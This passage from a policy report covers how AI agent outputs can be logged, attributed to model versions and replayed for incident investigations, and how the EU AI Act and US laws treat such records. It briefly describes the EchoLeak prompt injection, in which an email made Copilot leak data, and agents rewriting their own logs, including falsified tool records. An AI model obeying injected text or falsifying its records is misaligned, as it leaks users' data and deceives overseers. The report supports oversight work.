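| Two highest logits at each output token | 32 kB | Finding where a re-run is likely to diverge |
| Activation fingerprints | 15 kB | Checking later which model ran |

The total is about 115 kB. The estimate allows four bytes for each token, logit and batch size, and 16 bytes to label each block of 16 cached tokens. The fingerprints take 7.25 bytes per output token, the most that Karvonen and colleagues needed in their tests.

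The first two rows are enough for recorded-output replay. With the third, an investigator who has the model can also use forced replay, resample, or try a fresh re-run. The batch and cache rows are needed only to reproduce the original calculation exactly, and they may not be enough if a kernel uses atomic additions.

Saving the exact tokens is safer than saving the conversation as text, because the prompt template can add things the user never typed, such as the date that misled Cooper and colleagues in their first comparison. Verma recommends hashing the template and recording fixed revisions of the model and tokenizer, since a repository's contents can change while its name stays the same. The recorded software versions should include the GPU driver and the compiled kernels, because an autotuner can pick different kernels on two identical machines.

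The cache row doesn't require another user's conversation. A server reuses cached entries only when the new request begins with the same text, so the investigator already has that text. The investigator still needs to know how the server computed the entries, which depends on the batch at the time. The batch record of the earlier request therefore has to be kept as long as the record of the later one.

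Saving the cache itself would be far more expensive. For Llama-3.1-70B, the server stores two lists per token in each of 80 layers, and each list holds 8 × 128 numbers of two bytes:

$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes per token}$$

For 10,000 tokens that comes to 3.3 GB, nearly 30,000 times the size of everything in the table.

Verma adds that exact replay may also need routing traces. A mixture-of-experts model such as Qwen3-30B-A3B picks 8 experts for each token in each of 48 layers. Recording those choices takes about 384 bytes per token, or 3.8 MB for this request. That is over 30 times the size of the rest of the record, so a company might save routing traces only for its riskiest requests.

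A service that handled a million such requests a day would produce 115 GB of records daily, excluding routing traces, and 21 TB in six months. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing those 21 TB would cost about $420 a month. The engineering needed to collect, protect and search the records would probably cost much more than the storage.

### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computer crime collect the most short-lived evidence first: the contents of memory before the contents of a disk, for example. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar "order of volatility" for AI systems, from the evidence that vanishes fastest to the evidence that lasts longest:

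1. GPU memory, including activations and the key-value cache
2. The complete prompt as the model received it, with system instructions and retrieved documents
3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit
4. The server's main memory and the running state of the agent software
5. Serving logs
6. The document store that the agent searches
7. Saved agent traces and the agent's own memory
8. Model weights and checkpoints
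9. Training data and the history of the training process

The server may overwrite the first item before a request finishes. Recovering it usually requires monitoring tools that were running before the incident. The second item is normally lost when the request ends unless the server or the agent software logs it. Batch sizes are also short-lived, because the server doesn't need them after a pass ends.

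Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the first to notice the harm is usually a customer or a company using someone else's model. With good logs, that party can get as far as the middle of this list. But the developer keeps the weights and training data, which last longest and often explain the most.

The order ranks evidence by how fast it decays if nobody interferes. Weights are among the more stable kinds, but a provider can retire a model overnight or restrict access to it as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face.

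Gruber and Hilgert found several of these gaps in the OpenClaw assistant. It writes some runtime logs to a temporary folder. It also doesn't log which tools were available to the model at a given moment, so an examiner has to infer this from the settings. The examiner can compare when files were last changed to work out which notes the model had read, but this gives only an indication. An earlier forensic study recovered no structured record of tool calls from the agent framework AutoGen.

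Investigators may never get the model's full reasoning either, because providers increasingly encrypted it during 2025, according to Gruber and Hilgert. They also caution that even the full reasoning may omit what shaped an answer.

### Linking an output to a model version

Once the provider in the financial assistant case has updated its model, any test the regulator runs will be on a different model. An investigator can copy a disk and examine it years later, but a customer of an AI service has no copy of the model.

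The model version attestation that Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for would give each output a timestamped link to the model version, its configuration, the documents it could retrieve and the serving context. They don't prescribe a mechanism, but a simple one could work in four steps:

1. When the provider deploys a version, it hashes the weights and configuration and deposits the hashes with an outside body.
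2. With each answer, it sends a signed receipt containing the time, a hash of the input and output, and the hash of the version.
3. The customer keeps the receipt with the conversation.
4. After an incident, the provider has to produce weights and settings that match the hash.

The provider can share the hash without revealing anything useful about the weights. If a customer edited the conversation, the text would no longer match the receipt. The provider, in turn, could not claim that a different version of the model must have produced the answer.

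A receipt shows what the provider claimed at the time, and the claim may be false. A dishonest provider could sign the hash of its best model while running a cheaper one. But it would have to lie before knowing which answers anyone would investigate, and an investigator with access to the declared weights could test the claim with Token-DiFR.

### What providers' interfaces reveal

Commercial services give customers much less than this. In November 2023, OpenAI added a seed setting to its interface and a "system fingerprint" to each response, which changes when the company changes its serving setup. OpenAI promised only that outputs would be mostly repeatable. Customers can tell from a changed fingerprint that two runs aren't comparable, but they can't tell which hardware or kernels were used.

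Some companies have since given customers less control over sampling. Anthropic's recent models reject non-default temperatures. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports that, according to Google's documentation, Gemini 3.6 Flash and later models ignore temperature and two related settings, top-p and top-k. A customer's log may therefore record a temperature of zero for an answer that the provider sampled at another temperature. A good log should record the settings the customer sent separately from those the provider confirms it applied.

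Model names are also weak evidence. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026), a study of a multi-stage language-model system, warns that the same model identifier may give different outputs later if the provider changes the model or its infrastructure. Interfaces don't normally report the batch size, the kernels or the origin of cached entries. A customer with careful logs can use recorded-output replay and resample whatever version the service now offers, but only the provider can attempt an exact re-run.

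Some developers have given up on exact replay and aim for a trustworthy record instead. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool for finding hazards in system designs. The tool passes a seed to the provider but doesn't assume that the output will repeat. For every call, it logs the time, the token counts and a hash of the prompt and the response. By default it doesn't save the text, to limit the data it holds. The hashes can confirm that somebody else's copy of a conversation is genuine, but if no copy survives, investigators have no text to replay.

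### How long to keep records, and who may see them

Ezell and colleagues recommend that an incident report contain what a company can share widely: the exact model and system version, settings such as temperature and seed, a description of the tools, and a redacted log. They recommend that the company keep the rest, which is sensitive, and give it to investigators on request.

That remainder includes the inputs and outputs of every component, not only those of the model. An agent may also contain filters, a second model that checks the first, and code that turns text into tool calls, and any of these could have failed. Ezell and colleagues also ask companies to log the changes to each version and to record the state of each tool, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent used it.

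In 2025, security researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data, a flaw known as EchoLeak. According to Ezell and colleagues, the public reports don't show whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for a request from its user, or recognised it as suspect and followed it anyway. These failures could need different fixes. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning.

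Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep complete logs for a default period and extend it when something needs investigating. They suggest a longer default period where mistakes could be more serious, for example when an agent helps with financial decisions, can spend money from a user's account or reads material about weapons.

Actual retention periods can be short. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing. A customer who discovers a wrong payment six weeks later may find that the provider has deleted its copy of the log. Ezell and colleagues accept zero retention but suggest strict limits on who qualifies for it.

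### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed logging rules, but they cover only "high-risk" systems. These are mostly systems used in sensitive fields such as employment, education, essential services and law enforcement, or as safety parts of regulated products. An online shop's refund agent probably wouldn't qualify. Algorithmic trading isn't listed as high-risk, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), so the Act may not require logs from an agent that trades shares.

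| Article | Who it binds | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, through the system's design | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Providers | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers, the organisations using the system | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and report serious incidents immediately to the provider and the authorities |
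| 73 | Providers | Report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, and investigate them |

None of these articles requires anyone to be able to replay an output. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires logs to cover events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and helping deployers monitor its operation. It sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. These minimum contents do not include the seed or the model version.

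Dehghantanha and Homayoun interpret Article 12 more broadly, as requiring enough traceability to reconstruct how the system functioned. A court might agree, but that requirement isn't in the article's text. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) found that the Act's provisions on high-risk documentation and record-keeping never use the words "agent" or "reasoning" and use "traceability" only once, without defining it.

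A company could therefore comply with the wording of the law and still keep a poor record. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty but fail to support the human oversight that Article 14 requires. For example, a list of tool calls might show that an agent made a payment and that a manager approved something that day, but not whether the manager approved that payment.

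The phrase "under their control" leaves another gap. Suppose a bank builds a high-risk credit system on a model rented from an AI company. The bank is the provider of the high-risk system, so it has the duty to keep logs. But the batch sizes and kernel choices are on the AI company's servers, so Articles 19 and 26 may not cover them.

Article 73 comes closest to protecting the evidence. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives shorter reporting deadlines of ten days after a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate without delay. Before it tells the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This would stop a provider from retraining a faulty model to see whether the fault goes away, but it doesn't clearly stop a routine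 update, and it doesn't require the provider to keep the old weights.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Articles 12, 19 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for systems in the sensitive fields the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. A system already on the market before the date that applies to it is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Article 73 has applied since August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page. But the rules defining high-risk systems were also postponed, so Article 73 probably has little practical effect until they apply.

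The same regulation gave the EU's AI Office stronger powers over systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and over systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. The AI Office can order a company to keep all the data it considers necessary, to explain its system and to give access to it. It can also inspect premises, copy records and appoint outside experts. It could therefore order a company to preserve a model and let investigators re-run it, but it can't recover a batch log that the company never made.

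Technical standards may eventually supply the missing detail. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and that a European one, prEN 18229-1, was at an earlier stage.

### Other rules

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. Ezell and colleagues quote its third draft, which called for developers to report the chain of events behind a serious incident "as far as it is reconstructable", along with a root cause analysis. The final code, published in July 2025, also calls for both. A developer that kept few records could truthfully report that little was reconstructable.

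Three American states regulate the developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same date. It also requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of these duties includes replaying an output, although auditors in Illinois could ask whether a company can do so.

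Older rules on business records are stricter about changes to those records. American broker-dealers that keep electronic records must either use storage that nobody can overwrite or keep an audit trail from which they can recreate the original of any record that is changed or deleted. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* points out that the rule leaves open whether an agent's prompts, retrieved documents and reasoning count as records. Under a national safety framework in China, operators of large-model services are to keep logs of system and user activity, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

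A record also has to be usable in court. In August 2025, the US federal judiciary published a proposed Rule of Evidence 707 for public comment. When a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert witness, the rule would hold that evidence to the standard for expert testimony, which requires sufficient data and a reliable method, reliably applied. Under the normal rulemaking procedure, it can't take effect before December 2027. The rule would probably matter most for re-runs. A party that ran a model 100 times to show why an agent made a payment would have to defend the method, including the number of runs and any difference between the tested version of the model and the original.

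### Which new duties would help most

A more specific logging duty would help the most investigations for the least money. Exact inputs, outputs, tool results, settings and version hashes take 52 kB in the worked example and are enough to establish what an agent did. The batch and cache records add only 16 kB, but a provider may have to change its serving software to collect them.

As *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains, the AI Act prescribes outcomes such as traceability, not particular designs, and a list of such fields in a statute would soon be out of date. Lawmakers could instead require companies to keep enough information to repeat or check an output, and leave the list of fields to a standard. Security specialists already write requirements at this level of detail. One from the security organisation OWASP, quoted in *Agentic process evidence* (2026),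 is that logs of critical agent actions include the approver's identity, the time, the parameters of the action and the outcome.

Logs lose much of their value if the provider deletes the model first. Articles 19 and 26 cover logs but don't mention weights, so a provider could keep prompts for six months but delete the model after three. The simplest fix would be to keep each model version for at least as long as its logs, and longer after a serious incident. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 TB, which would cost about $40 a month to store at the same assumed price. Keeping it runnable is harder, because the provider also needs the old software and the right kind of GPU.

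Repeatable modes slow the server down, which makes them more expensive to run. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) argues that reproducibility is essential in fields such as medical diagnosis and legal reasoning. Requiring repeatable modes for all uses would be hard to justify, since most outputs never lead to a dispute and, as *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* argues, not every difference between runs matters. Requiring them only for agents that can move money or delete data would be easier to defend. Even for those agents, a repeatable mode is of little use without a saved seed and a preserved model, so the duties to keep both should come first.

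Access for outside investigators, such as the on-site access that Ezell and colleagues suggest, requires little computing but is the most demanding measure for companies. Without it, the company under investigation decides which replays to run and which results to report. The AI Office's new powers provide for such access in Europe, but only for the systems it supervises and for investigations under the AI Act, so they don't help a customer in an ordinary contract dispute.

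### Cost, privacy, trade secrets and security

The figures above suggest that storage costs are a weak objection to logging, at least for text. Images, video and long agent runs take more space. An agent resends its whole conversation at every step, but the log can store just the new tokens and a reference to the rest.

Privacy is a much stronger objection. People tell chatbots about their health, money and relationships, and a six-month archive of those conversations is dangerous even if nobody misuses it on purpose. The AI Act allows data-protection law to override its six-month minimum. Ezell and colleagues also report that confidentiality agreements can prevent companies from keeping or sharing logs.

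Companies can reduce the risk by handling the text of conversations differently from the rest of the record. Seeds, batch sizes and version hashes contain none of that text, so a company could keep them for years. It could encrypt the text, delete it sooner by default, and keep it longer only for risky uses or after a complaint. If it deletes the text but keeps a hash of it, a user who saved the conversation can still prove that the copy is genuine. The hash should include a secret random value. Otherwise, anyone with the hash could recover a short answer such as "approved" by hashing likely answers until one matched.

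Under this compromise, replay is impossible in any form if neither side kept the text. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* is a small-scale example. Outsiders can check the calculations from its published files, but the files leave out the raw prompts and responses, and the paper doesn't claim that anyone can replay the original calls.

Privacy rules can also conflict with storage that nobody can change. A company that is legally required to delete a customer's data can't remove it from a write-once archive. One solution is to encrypt each customer's records with a separate key and destroy the key when the customer asks for deletion. The archive still shows that a record existed and that nobody altered it, but nobody can read it. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's NovaFabric takes a related approach, attaching a cryptographic attestation when someone redacts a record.

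Companies also worry that investigators will learn their system prompts, software and weights. Much of this can stay on the company's premises, because an outside expert can watch a forced replay on the company's own servers and take away only the scores. A court or regulator can also bind the expert to secrecy. The EU's rules protect business secrets when a company asks to see the AI Office's file, but they also let the AI Office use and disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement, so secrecy is not a reason to refuse an investigation.

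One security objection is that agent logs can contain passwords and access keys, which makes them attractive to thieves. The logging software should replace each one with a label before saving the record, so that a replay can substitute a harmless dummy value. The other objection is that a preserved model may itself be dangerous, as in the Hugging Face case. Keeping an encrypted copy offline, with several keyholders, would prevent casual use while allowing a supervised test later.

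Security is another reason to keep better records, because an agent with access to its own log can rewrite it. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* treats such a log as the agent's own account of events, however detailed it is. The software that writes the log should therefore run where the agent has no access to it, especially since METR found falsified tool records in some of the Hugging Face transcripts.

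Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability can also discourage companies from documenting incidents, since a detailed log may help someone sue them. As long as logging is voluntary, the company with the worst records may be the hardest to sue. A legal duty to keep logs would remove that advantage, especially if courts could hold a missing record against a company that should have kept it.
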